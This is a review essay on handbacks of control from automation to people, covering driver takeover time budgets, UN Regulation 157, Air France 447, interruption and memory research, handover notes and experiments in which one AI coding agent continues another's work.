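Whether a takeover counts as better also depends on the measure. Some researchers use the shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre, and a driver can score well on that by braking hard. Liang and colleagues cite Radlmayr's objection that such braking is unnatural and uncomfortable. It can also surprise the driver behind.

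### How much warning is enough

The experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The review proposes that cars should instead calculate a budget for each situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is spare time to allow for prediction errors and an unhurried manoeuvre. Across ten experiments with enough data, the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended time budgets left a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds. Liang and colleagues infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

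These averages are a shaky basis for a design rule. In eight of the eleven experiments in the table, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer, so the averages partly reflect what researchers chose to test. An experiment that compares 4 and 7 seconds cannot show that 10 is best. Wu's experiment also strongly affects the mean buffer, which falls to about 5.3 seconds without it. Li and colleagues tested buffers directly, from 3 to 6 seconds, and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset limit.

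A time budget can probably also be too long. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that takeovers improve as the budget grows, reach a peak, and then slowly get worse. The evidence for the improvement is much stronger than for the decline, since hurried drivers do worse in many experiments. Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to 60 seconds, and safety stopped improving well before that. Huang and Pitts warn that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, but older drivers in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Any decline may be mostly in comfort and efficiency.

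Cars can't always give drivers the ideal amount of time to take over, because the time available depends on how far ahead the car can detect a problem. If a car's sensors reach 200 metres (an invented figure), a stationary obstacle at the edge of that range is 9 seconds away at 80 km/h but only 5.5 seconds away at 130 km/h.

### Failures without any alert

A time budget is useful only if the automation detects that it needs a person. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car whose sensors misread the lane markings. The system may be unable to detect the error, so the car may leave its lane without a takeover request.

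McDonald and colleagues treat the physical, visual and mental parts of a takeover as three processes that start together when the driver notices something important. The slowest determines when the driver can act.

When a car issues a takeover request, these processes start with the request. In a silent failure, they start only when the driver notices the problem. Suppose a car begins to drift and will leave the road in 6 seconds, and the driver needs 3 seconds to respond to a clear signal (the numbers are invented). An immediate alert leaves 3 seconds to spare. Without an alert, a driver who notices the drift after 4 seconds responds one second too late, despite reacting just as quickly.

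McDonald and colleagues list four factors that significantly affect takeover time: the time budget, previous takeovers, handheld tasks and silent failures. They also found that drivers respond to emergencies after automated driving much as they do in manual driving, but later. Silent failures remained a gap in the research, and *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (2021) describes a simulator experiment meant to help fill it.

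### A legal minimum for cars

Some rules already limit how abruptly a car may hand back control. United Nations (2020) Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, came into force in January 2021. The amended text from the United Nations covers cars that drive themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. It calls a request to take over a transition demand, and requires the following steps:

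1. The car gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and keeps driving. It also stops any entertainment on its built-in screens.
2. Within 4 seconds, the signal becomes stronger and includes a vibration or another warning the driver can feel.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, the car brings itself to a stop. It may not begin to do so until 10 seconds after the start of the demand, unless there is a severe failure.

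Taking hold of the wheel ends automatic driving only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or a mirror. A driver holding the wheel can also override the system by steering, braking or accelerating.

For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop first if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car that keeps its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal limit for this manoeuvre, needs

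distance = 36.1 × 10 + 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 361 + 163 = 524 metres

This takes about 19 seconds in all. For an unplanned event, the car must give the demand as soon as it detects the problem, so there may be much less time.

Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time, though Eriksson's slowest driver took more than 25 seconds when there was no hurry. The regulation protects well against a car that nobody is driving, but it does less for the quality of the driving afterwards, since the Leeds drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily.

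### How much control passes at once

Under the regulation, the car may not switch from automated driving to a simpler system that keeps steering or controlling its speed. After such a switch, a driver could wrongly believe that the car was still driving itself. The car may still provide some steering support after the handback, gradually reducing it so that the driver gets used to steering.

A gradual transfer makes the most sense when the automation has been holding a large correction. The 747's autopilot had turned the control wheel as far left as it could, so when the captain disconnected it with a button, he took over the whole imbalance at once. If the autopilot had released the wheel slowly, he could have felt the plane pulling to the right, as long as his hands were on the wheel.

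Fading support has drawbacks too. While it fades, the same movement of the steering wheel can have a slightly different effect from one second to the next. The drivers on Russell and colleagues' test track had to relearn their steering when the wheel became more sensitive, but not when it only became heavier or lighter. A car that gradually reduces an assisting push on the steering wheel may therefore be easier to take over than one that gradually changes how far the road wheels turn. Shared steering can also make it unclear whether the driver or the car is responsible for the next bend.

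These are inferences from experiments on other questions. A fair comparison would give drivers the same warning and the same bend, with either a full disconnection or fading support, and measure their driving until well after the support had gone. Measuring only while the support was active would favour the gradual transfer, because the car would still be sharing the steering.

### Who starts the change

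People who start a change of control themselves choose when it happens and also know that it has happened. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) reports two experiments for NASA that tested how much this knowledge matters.

The 17 students in the first experiment had to keep two simulated reservoirs at the right level, reset any of four gauges that went too high, and click on a bar when it turned red. The computer could take over only the gauges. In some sessions, the students decided when to hand the gauges over and when to take them back. In others, the computer took over the gauges when a student's performance dropped, and either the student or the computer decided when the student would get them back. The computer signaled each switch it made with a tone and a change on the display.

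Montgomery counted mode errors, in which a student responded to a gauge that the computer was already handling.

| Who switched to automatic | Who switched back to manual | Mode errors per screen update under automation |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 1.4% |
| Computer | Student | 6.1% |
| Computer | Computer | 9.4% |

The students were most confused when the computer made every switch, even though the gauges were automatic for less of the time than when the students chose when to take them back.

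In the second experiment, with 18 students, Montgomery changed the arrangement in which the computer had made every switch. The computer now signalled when to switch, in either direction, and the student pressed the key. The rate of mode errors under this arrangement no longer differed significantly from the rate when the computer switched to automatic and the student switched back. Montgomery suggests that taking part in the switch helped students keep track of who was responsible for the gauges. This is plausible, but it relies on comparing two experiments with different students, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that the rates were equal.

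Mode errors are also not a transition cost, because they happen while the computer is doing the task and not after a handback.

Letting people decide when control switched also had a drawback. Students who controlled every switch used the automation much less and caught 86% of the high gauges, compared with 95% under the most heavily automated arrangement. Reservoir control was about equally good under both. The scoring may have encouraged students to keep handling the gauges themselves, since they earned points only for those they reset by hand.

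The US Army experiment by Vogl and colleagues tested a similar choice with 24 military pilots. In the voluntary condition, a coloured switch prompted the pilot to automate a task or take it back, and the pilot decided whether to do so. In the forced condition, the system made every change and the pilot could not overrule it. Pilots completed both conditions with and without an extra panel that showed their estimated workload and the thresholds for switching. The simulation froze from time to time, and the pilots answered questions that tested the three levels of situation awareness, scored from 0 to 1.

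| | Forced, no panel | Forced, panel | Voluntary, no panel | Voluntary, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Pilots understood the situation considerably better when they made the switches themselves, but part of this difference may come from the questions. One comprehension question was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which is easier to answer for someone who has just made the switches. Pilots' average perception scores were lower when they made the switches themselves.

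The panel increased workload on a combined measure, and Vogl and colleagues recommend making voluntary switching without it the default. They write in their summary that comprehension and projection were both better in the conditions without the panel. The averages support this for comprehension, but projection was much better with the panel.

There are good arguments for forced changes in some cases, because a voluntary change gives a busy person one more decision to make, and a person who is asleep or incapacitated cannot make it at all. The lane-keeping regulation combines the two approaches. The car signals the driver to take over, the driver completes the handback, and the car stops if the driver does not.

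### Handbacks at preset times

A system can also hand back control on a schedule, to keep people ready for a sudden handback. Lyu, Li and Lee tested this in *The Effects of Adaptive Automation on Pilots' Flight Control Performance* with 26 student pilots in a Cessna simulator. Each student flew two flights that ended with an engine failure after 42 minutes. On one flight, the autopilot flew the plane until the failure. On the other, it also handed control to the student for two minutes at the 10-minute and 30-minute marks. The students did not know whether or when the handovers or the engine failure would happen.

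After the failure, students who had flown by hand earlier in the flight kept the wings closer to level, with an average roll angle of 6.4 degrees compared with 9.2 degrees on the other flight. Their pitch and roll also varied about half as much, although their average pitch was not significantly different. While the autopilot was flying, they looked at the attitude indicator more than twice as often (139 glances compared with 61).

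The extra glances suggest that the students were following the flight more closely, perhaps because they expected another handback. But they had also just flown by hand for four minutes, and that practice alone could explain the steadier control. A comparison with students who practised for four extra minutes before take-off would help to separate the two explanations. Lyu and colleagues scored how level and steady the plane was, but not how well the students landed it.

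### Air France 447

The handback on Air France 447 was abrupt in all three ways: the system started it, it came without warning, and the pilots lost several kinds of help at once. The BEA's final report, published in July 2012, gives a much fuller account than the note from the previous year.

The captain had left for a rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. They expected turbulence, so they had warned the cabin crew and slowed down slightly. Then ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became wrong. The flight computers rejected the data and the autopilot disconnected.

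| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. The plane rolls right, and the pilot flying steers left and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | The speed on the left-hand display becomes correct again, after 29 seconds. |
| 2:10:49 | The roll is under control and the nose is down to about 6 degrees above the horizon. |
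| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues. The pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns at about this time. The stall warning stops within seconds, while the plane is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends. |

The copilots understood from the disconnection that they had to fly the plane, and within 11 seconds they knew they had lost the speed readings. But they did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, although both had practised it in a simulator during the previous year.

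They may also not have realised how the plane had changed. The flight computers normally prevent the pilot from flying too slowly, but that protection ended when the speed data was lost. The crew got a message that protections were lost, but the displays did not show which ones, and the BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed that the plane could not stall. The crew had also just slowed down, so the engines were at 84% of their rated speed, while level flight needed 95%.

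Some of the information that remained was misleading. The flight director disappeared from the displays, then returned with nose-up commands. The procedure for unreliable airspeed requires switching it off, which the pilots had not done. The stall warning was more misleading because it stopped when the plane was so deep in the stall that the speed readings became invalid. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down about half a minute later, which was the right direction, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

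The BEA attributed the excessive first control movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. According to FlightGlobal, the BEA added that a lack of training in high-altitude handling made the problem worse. The copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning.

Surprise alone does not explain the accident. By 2:10:49, 44 seconds after the handback, the pilot flying had largely brought the plane back under control, and one of the speed displays was correct. The fatal climb into the stall came after that. The BEA suggests he may have thought the plane was going too fast, since he had reduced thrust just before the stall warning. By then his main difficulty was probably understanding the situation.

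This accident shows that pilots can know at once that they have control and still not find out what state the plane is in. The missing warning, the size of the change, the false readings and the captain's absence all occurred together, so the accident cannot show how much each was to blame. A single accident also cannot show how often such a handback ends badly. In earlier incidents that the BEA studied, crews often said that they too had doubted the stall warning, and those crews evidently survived.

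It is also unclear how the handback could have been much gentler. The autopilot could not keep flying on speed data that the computers had rejected, so it could neither give ten seconds' notice nor release control gradually. The lane-keeping regulation makes an exception for severe failures for a similar reason, but it lets the car begin stopping immediately, which a plane at 35,000 feet cannot do.

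## What the person taking over needs to be shown

The copilots of Air France 447 never worked out what state their plane was in. Anyone who takes over a task has to recall what they were trying to do and find out what has changed since they last worked on it. Memory helps with the aim but is no use for changes that happened while someone or something else was doing the work.

### How goals fade

Psychologists have studied the role of memory mainly by interrupting people, who leave a task, do something else and then return. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that people keep goals in ordinary memory, where they fade and compete like other memories. In their model every goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal determines what a person does next:

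activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is how many times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the time in seconds since they formed it. A goal's activation rises when the person thinks about it and falls as time passes.

Suppose an air traffic controller decides to turn a plane north and thinks of this plan 20 times in two seconds. (The numbers are invented, but the model allows about ten times a second.) The plan then has an activation of ln(20/√2) = 2.65. The phone rings, and when the plan is a minute old, its activation has dropped to ln(20/√60) = 0.95. A goal that came up in the call two seconds ago, and that the controller has thought of ten times, has an activation of ln(10/√2) = 1.96. The controller will probably keep thinking about the call, but activation also fluctuates at random, so the plan sometimes comes to mind instead.

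In the model, the controller reliably recalls the plan only if a cue adds more than 1.0 to the plan's activation. The cue can be an object on the desk or another thought, but it works only if the controller had it in mind together with the plan before turning away. The plane's symbol on the radar screen could be a cue, but a message that arrived during the call could not.

The formula also implies that forgetting slows down. Without further reminders, a goal loses as much activation between one second and one minute (½ × ln 60, or about 2.05) as between one minute and one hour.

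Altmann and Trafton tested the model with a computer simulation of people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. They later measured the delay itself in *Task Interruption* (2004), in which 96 students played a game that involved supplying tanks and sending them on missions. Ten times in every 20 minutes, the game disappeared and the students had to classify radar targets for 30 to 45 seconds. Their resumption lag, the time between returning to the game and their first action in it, averaged 3.8 seconds. Without an interruption, 1.9 seconds passed between actions, so returning added about two seconds even though the game had been paused.

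An alert warned the students two to eight seconds before each interruption. During this time, half could still see the game and the other half saw a blank screen. With eight seconds' warning, students who could see the game resumed it faster, which fits the idea that they were linking their goals to things on the screen. With two or four seconds, seeing the game made no difference.

This is fairly weak support for the model. The gap opened because the students with a blank screen got slower; a longer warning did not make those who could see the game any faster. The effect also narrowly missed significance when Altmann and Trafton combined all four of their experiments (p = .060).

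Trafton (2003) found that people resumed a task faster after an eight-second warning than after none, although people without a warning improved with practice. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions, for interruptions of up to a minute. Many handbacks follow much longer absences, so a resumption time of two seconds is probably near the low end.

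A reminder can also come after the interruption. Trafton, Altmann and Brock (2005) tested this in *Huh, what was I doing?* with 44 students playing the same tank game. Students who returned to a red arrow pointing at their last action resumed faster than those without a reminder. Leaving the mouse cursor where it had been did not help. Earlier studies by Czerwinski and colleagues had found little benefit from markers, but they measured total time on a task, which can hide a difference of a few seconds.

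All these reminders refer to something the person did or saw. *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) found that people had more trouble resuming a simple puzzle when its visual cues had changed in their absence. Automation changes things all the time, so an arrow to the operator's last action is not much help if the machine has taken forty more since.

### Displays for a task that keeps moving

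A good display can help an operator follow a task while automation runs it. Ballas and colleagues tested this with 20 people from a US Navy laboratory, two of them licensed pilots. Each tracked an enemy plane with a joystick and also judged whether approaching aircraft and missile sites were hostile. The computer took over the judgements whenever tracking became harder, then gave them back.

Five people used each of four interfaces. To measure the automation deficit (the initial drop in performance), the researchers compared the first decision after the automation stopped with the seventh, about a minute later.

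| Display | Input | Response times after the handback |
|---|---|---|
| Moving symbols, as on a radar screen | Touchscreen | As fast on the first decision as on the seventh |
| Moving symbols | Keypad | Slow on the first decision, faster on the seventh |
| Table of figures | Touchscreen | Slow on the first decision, faster on the seventh |
| Table of figures | Keypad | Slow on both |

People with the graphical touch display had almost no deficit. People with the table and keypad, which Ballas and colleagues call the command language interface, also had little deficit, but only because they were still slow at the seventh decision.

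Averaged across all decisions, the four interfaces did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy. People with the three interfaces that were slower at first caught up around the fourth to sixth decisions, when fewer targets appeared. From the averages alone, researchers would have concluded that the interface did not matter.

The result is tentative because only five people used each interface, though it held up when 12 of the participants returned four months later. It is also unclear whether the graphical display helped by giving people a better picture of the targets. Its users noticed that activity picked up just before each handback, whereas those with the table did not, so the graphical group may have done better partly because they knew when their turn was coming.

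The deficit was smaller with the graphical display when people had to judge targets from their movements, but smaller with the table when they only had to confirm what a colour meant. In the first moments after a handback, people using the touchscreen tracked the enemy plane less well than people using the keypad, probably because pointing at the screen interfered with steering with the joystick.

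Ballas's participants could watch the targets while the computer judged them. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, tried to help operators who had not been watching at all. Twenty-two students monitored nine values, such as wind strength and thruster power, on the display of a simulated ship that held its position automatically. In half of the scenarios, they had to do an unrelated task for about two minutes. An alarm then sounded, and they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach". In half of the scenarios, arrows marked the values that had risen or fallen considerably.

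| | Correct responses | Time for a correct response |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 s |
| Interruption, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 s |
| Interruption, arrows | 78% | 23.9 s |

The arrows made up for almost all of the lost accuracy but only 2.5 of the 11.8 seconds of delay. The 2.5-second gain is uncertain because it was significant only in a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that arrows can only help. Each student faced only three scenarios per condition, so the gain in accuracy amounts to 0.6 of a scenario per student.

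According to van der Kleij and colleagues, the delay remained because the arrows showed students what had changed but not what they had been doing. Part of the delay may have a simpler cause. Students who had watched throughout had already read most of the nine values when the alarm sounded, and the others still had to read them.

When students were not interrupted, they did no better with arrows than without them (70% correct compared with 80%, not a significant difference). A display of changes may therefore be most useful if it appears only when someone has been away.

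### Notes and logs

Much digital work stays as it was left when nobody is working on it, so the next person can reconstruct a lot from the files. A handover note, a written account of the task's state, can save some of that effort. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* compares several ways of producing one.

Thirteen students spent ten minutes playing a game loosely based on nursing, in which they fetched medicine for five patients and carried messages between rooms. They could not finish in time, and then had five minutes to write a note for the person taking over. Software reliably logged where they went and what they picked up, but not the conversations in which they learned what patients needed. The students' notes covered those conversations but contained mistakes.

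GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, then wrote alternative notes. One version used only the log. Another summarised the log and the student's note directly. For a third, a program turned both sources into lists of facts, compared the lists, marked contradictions and removed outdated facts. The model then wrote the note from the result.

For each note, the researchers calculated how much searching its correct statements would save a successor and how much its false statements would add. The students' own notes saved a median of 159 units of searching and added 136. Notes from the reconciled facts saved 549 and added 46. Direct summaries saved about as much as the reconciled notes but added 180, because the model repeated the students' mistakes and made some of its own. Notes from the log alone saved less than the reconciled notes but typically contained no false statements.

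The advantage of reconciling the facts first largely disappeared with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose direct summaries were at least as good. The extra step still lets readers trace a statement to the log, the student or both.

The calculation also leaves out advice, such as to deal with one patient at a time, which made up an average of 35% of the clauses in the students' notes. More importantly, nobody continued the game, so the savings are estimates of what a reader could do with a note.

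### One agent continues another's work

Experiments with AI agents do include a successor. They also separate the effects of missing context from those of fading memory, which usually occur together in people. An agent that takes over from another never knew about the earlier work, so it cannot have forgotten it. If it does better with more context, the difference comes from the context it was missing.

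In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) had the language model Qwen start 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that check each solution. They froze the files at up to three moments in each task, which gave 181 handoff points: after Qwen's first change to the program, after the first test result, and after the first change that followed a failed test. Three models (Qwen itself, Gemma and Devstral) then continued from every handoff point, once with each of four kinds of context, for a total of 2,172 runs.

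All successors got the original task and the files. Some also got the full log of Qwen's work, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed headings such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the median number of events (the successor's actions and their results).

| Context | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
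| Full log | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Structured note | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

When continuing its own work, Qwen needed more than twice as many events with the files alone as with both the files and the log. Its skill was the same in both cases, so the difference is a fairly clean measure of the effect of missing context.

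When the three models started tasks themselves, their median runs were 107, 49 and 167 events long. If these figures cover whole runs, as they seem to, a successor given only the half-finished program's files did about as much work as an agent starting from scratch.

The full log increased the median length of the first prompt from 7,200 to 87,000 characters. Successors still processed 50 to 59% less text over the whole task, because they took fewer steps and an agent rereads its context at each step. Summaries and structured notes reduced the text processed by 42 to 63% and kept the first prompt to about 10,000 characters.

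Context had less effect on the share of tasks solved. The full log raised that share significantly for all three models, but the notes did so only for Devstral. The percentages overstate how capable the successors were, because at 61 of the 181 handoff points Qwen had already solved the problem and the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. At the 110 points where ordinary work remained, successors with only the files solved 14 to 24% of the tasks, and those with the best kind of context solved 24 to 28%.

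Missing context added the most work when the handoff came after a failed test. Successors with only the files then needed a median of 122 events (Qwen) or 191 (Devstral), since the files do not show what failed or why a line changed. The best context raised the share of tasks solved after these handoffs by 13 percentage points for Qwen and 19 for Devstral, but there were only 31 such handoffs, so the gains amount to four and six more tasks.

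### When more history hurts

The full log was the best context for every successor in that experiment. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) found that it can also do harm. They tested two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol, each combining a cheap, weaker model with an expensive, stronger one. Each pair worked on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching models at one of seven points. The files the first model had changed always stayed in place.

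The table shows the share of tasks solved and the cost per task. The figures for a model working alone differ between columns because each column includes only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch.

| | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
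| Stronger model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Switch with full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Switch with summary by the first model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Switch without history | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

Without the history, a stronger model that took over from a weaker one solved more tasks, especially in the GPT pair, while a weaker model that took over from a stronger one solved fewer. The history is useful when the earlier work was good, but a record of mistakes can apparently mislead even a capable successor.

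For the Claude pair, the best response to a struggling weaker model was to discard its history and files and give the original task to the stronger model. Ganz and colleagues calculated from separate runs that this would have solved 79.2% of tasks for $0.90, including the cost of the wasted work. That is more tasks solved, at a lower cost, than switching with full history. Switching without the history but with the files solved 72.4%, which suggests that the leftover files were themselves a handicap.

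Providing too much history or too little raises costs. With the full history, each step by the stronger Claude model cost 2.2 times as much as with a summary, while the number of steps was similar. Without history, the weaker models took 1.6 times (Claude) or 2.0 times (GPT) as many steps as with a summary, perhaps because they had to rederive information the stronger model already had.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. KC and Budathoki's main experiment mostly resembles a switch to a weaker model, because Qwen solved more tasks from the files alone than Gemma or Devstral did. They also labelled the log as a record of earlier work and told the successor to check it. Ganz and colleagues passed on the full history without any sign that the model had changed, so the stronger model had no reason to treat the earlier steps as another model's work. Labelling the history that way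 might remove some of the harm, but neither paper tested this.

A weaker model's history is not always harmful either. Ganz and colleagues also tested the GPT pair on questions that required long web searches. With the full history, the stronger model closed 96% of the gap between the two models, compared with 36% in programming. The stronger model can use a relevant web page no matter which model found it, but it has to notice and undo a misguided change to a program. Switching still cost more than starting again.

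### What a short note should keep

If the full history is too long to pass on, someone has to choose what to keep. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing, using 739 artificial tasks in which a model had to continue a conversation, a customer's order or a report on programming work. Each task had 8 to 17 requirements, such as respecting an earlier decision or not repeating a completed step. The study tested six models, but only GPT-5.4 was tested with all the kinds of context.

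| Context for GPT-5.4 | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| The most recent messages | 44.7% |
| Summary in prose | 42.8% |
| Structured note | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct state of the task, supplied by the researchers | 85.3% |

The structured note's advantage probably comes from keeping older facts, not from its length, since the recent messages and the summary were cut to the same length. In a separate test with 300 programming tasks, structured notes kept on average 93% of the relevant file locations that the first agent had come across, while the most recent messages kept 13%. All six models were better at finding the relevant code with the structured note.

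The result for the 739 tasks is more fragile. When Li and colleagues added a requirement to report an order's status correctly, five of the six models met all requirements less often with the structured note than with the recent messages. The difference was clearly larger than chance for only one of the five. Even so, the result shows how much a short note's value depends on whether it contains the fact the successor turns out to need.

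Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 missed at least one requirement in 42% of the tasks. The history contained the necessary information, but the model had to work out from a long record which facts still held. When it was given the current state directly, the failure rate fell to 15%. A handover note that separates current facts from outdated ones therefore leaves the successor less to work out.

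### From models to people

These experiments do not measure how long a person would take, and that time cannot be calculated from counts of events and tokens. People also skim when they are tired or in a hurry, which agents do not do. A log of 87,000 characters is roughly 15,000 words, which takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute. A full log may therefore be the best context for a model but useless to someone who wants to continue within five minutes.

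A user may also remember why they wanted the task done, information a successor model had only if it was in the context. But the user may have an outdated idea of how far the work has progressed, a problem a model starting fresh doesn't have. Because history helped weaker successors and hurt stronger ones, it also matters whether the user is better or worse at the task than the agent, and this will vary between users.

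If the files do not record which test failed or why a line changed, neither a person nor a model taking over can learn it from them. The person may find out faster than a model, or by asking someone, but will still have to do some extra work unless the agent leaves a record.

### When the note is wrong

A false statement in a handover note can be worse than a missing one, because the successor may act on it. The nursing-game study assumed that a false statement costs a successor three times as much as having no information. A statement that saves one unit of searching when true and costs three when false is worth acting on unchecked only if it is right at least 75% of the time:

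p × 1 = (1 − p) × 3, so p = 0.75

The researchers chose the factor of three, and it would be very different for other tasks. A wrong cell reference in a spreadsheet might waste a minute, while a false statement that a backup exists could lead to the loss of the whole project.

Li and colleagues consider a note that wrongly records a step as done. A later agent could then skip the step and repeat the mistake in its own note. Wrongly recording a step as unfinished is usually less serious, because the later agent will look into it and probably notice the error. The exception is a step that must not happen twice, such as a payment.

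Correct notes do not always prevent a successor from repeating completed work. Li and colleagues examined 19 tasks in which the context clearly recorded that an agent had already updated a customer's address. In 2 of 114 continuations with a structured note, the successor updated it again. This did not happen when the successor had the recent messages.

None of these experiments deliberately put errors into notes to measure the harm they cause. KC and Budathoki saw a hint of harm from notes when Gemma solved slightly fewer of the unfinished tasks with notes than with the files alone. They suggest that notes can hurt when they leave out crucial evidence or when the successor trusts the first agent's interpretation too much.

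The best evidence about people comes from the Berlin life-support simulation, where many students accepted a wrong diagnosis they could have checked. A handover note is similar in that someone else has done the analysis and checking it takes the reader some effort.

A note could be easier to check if it showed the source of each statement. The reader could rely on what the log confirms and concentrate on claims that rest on someone's memory. The program in the nursing-game study tracked these sources, along with contradictions between the log and the student, but the finished notes did not show them. No one has yet tested whether source labels would lead people to check the right things.

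## How handbacks from AI agents differ from those in vehicles and control rooms

A false handover note does less harm when the reader has time to check it. On Air France 447, the recording ended less than four and a half minutes after the handback, while someone who gets a half-written document back from an AI agent usually has hours to check it. Some other differences between agents and the older systems make the handback harder.

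### Time pressure

Files usually stay as they are until the user acts, so a user who is slow to start loses only time, whereas a driver who is slow to take over may crash. In this respect the work is more like Altmann and Trafton's tank game, which paused while the students were away, except that an agent has made changes while the user was away.

There are exceptions:

- **Live transactions.** Anthropic grouped the actions that agents took through its public interface for developers. One group was trading cryptocurrency for profit, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. If such an agent stops with a trade open, the price keeps moving.
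- **Running systems.** Other agents in the same data deployed bug fixes to live websites or monitored the health of computer systems. A half-deployed fix can leave a site broken for its visitors, and when a monitoring agent stops, nobody may be watching.
- **Expiring sessions.** OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that ChatGPT operates on a remote computer. Sign-ins there last only until they expire. A user who returns the next day may have to sign in again, and the appointment the agent had found may be gone.

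These exceptions are probably a minority for now. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's data, and no other field made up more than a few percent, though some software work is also done on live systems.

### Absent users and unseen decisions

Most participants in the older experiments sat in front of the system and knew they might have to take over. The user of an agent may not be there. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps working after the user has closed the computer or turned off the phone. Some products do require the user's attention. According to OpenAI, an agent in its Atlas browser pauses on sensitive sites such as banks to make sure the user is watching. The lane-keeping regulation similarly requires cars to check that the driver is attentive.

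Programming agents are moving toward handing back control less often. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that change files or run commands. Recent versions start in auto mode instead, where a second model reviews the actions. Anthropic writes that this mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Many users had already chosen to let the agent act without any manual approval. In Anthropic's earlier usage data, new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

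Most of the user's absences are short. A turn, the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop, lasted a median of 45 seconds in Anthropic's data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a median of about 20 seconds for Claude Code in sessions that open-source developers agreed to publish. But one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. A developer who sends 50 requests a day would have a turn that long about once every 20 working days.

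An AI agent can make many decisions even in a short turn. In the *SWE-chat* collection, agents took about nine actions per user prompt, such as reading a file or running a command (2 million actions across 229,000 prompts). In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project. A developer who takes over such a program has to continue code they did not write.

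A user returning to an AI agent's work can see its files but not the options it rejected, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone can see most of what matters on the road. The closest match among the older experiments is the ship simulation by van der Kleij and colleagues, in which students came back to changed readings after two minutes on another task. An absent user had no information to process, so they did not monitor badly or process information passively.

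Users may also be least involved in the tasks that are hardest to take over. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes marked a person as involved when none was.

### Undoing the work or sending it back

A programmer taking over from an AI agent can often return to an earlier state of the work, while a pilot has to take over a plane in whatever state it is in. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each prompt, and the user can restore the files to any recent checkpoint. A user who can't follow the agent's last hour of work can restart from a point they understood, which no participant in the older experiments could do.

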